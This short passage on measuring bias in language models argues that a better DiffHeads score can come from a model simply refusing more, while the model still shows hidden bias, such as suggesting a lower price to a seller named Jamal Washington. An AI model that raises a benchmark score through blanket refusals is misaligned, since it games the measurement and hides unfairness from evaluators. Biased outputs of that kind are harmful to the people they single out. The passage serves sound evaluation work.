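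A better DiffHeads score cannot show that a model is less biased, because a model can improve its score just by refusing more often. A model that declines to say whether men or women are more trustworthy could still suggest a lower price when the seller is called Jamal Washington. Detecting that bias requires asking the same question about different people in a task where the model has to give an answer.
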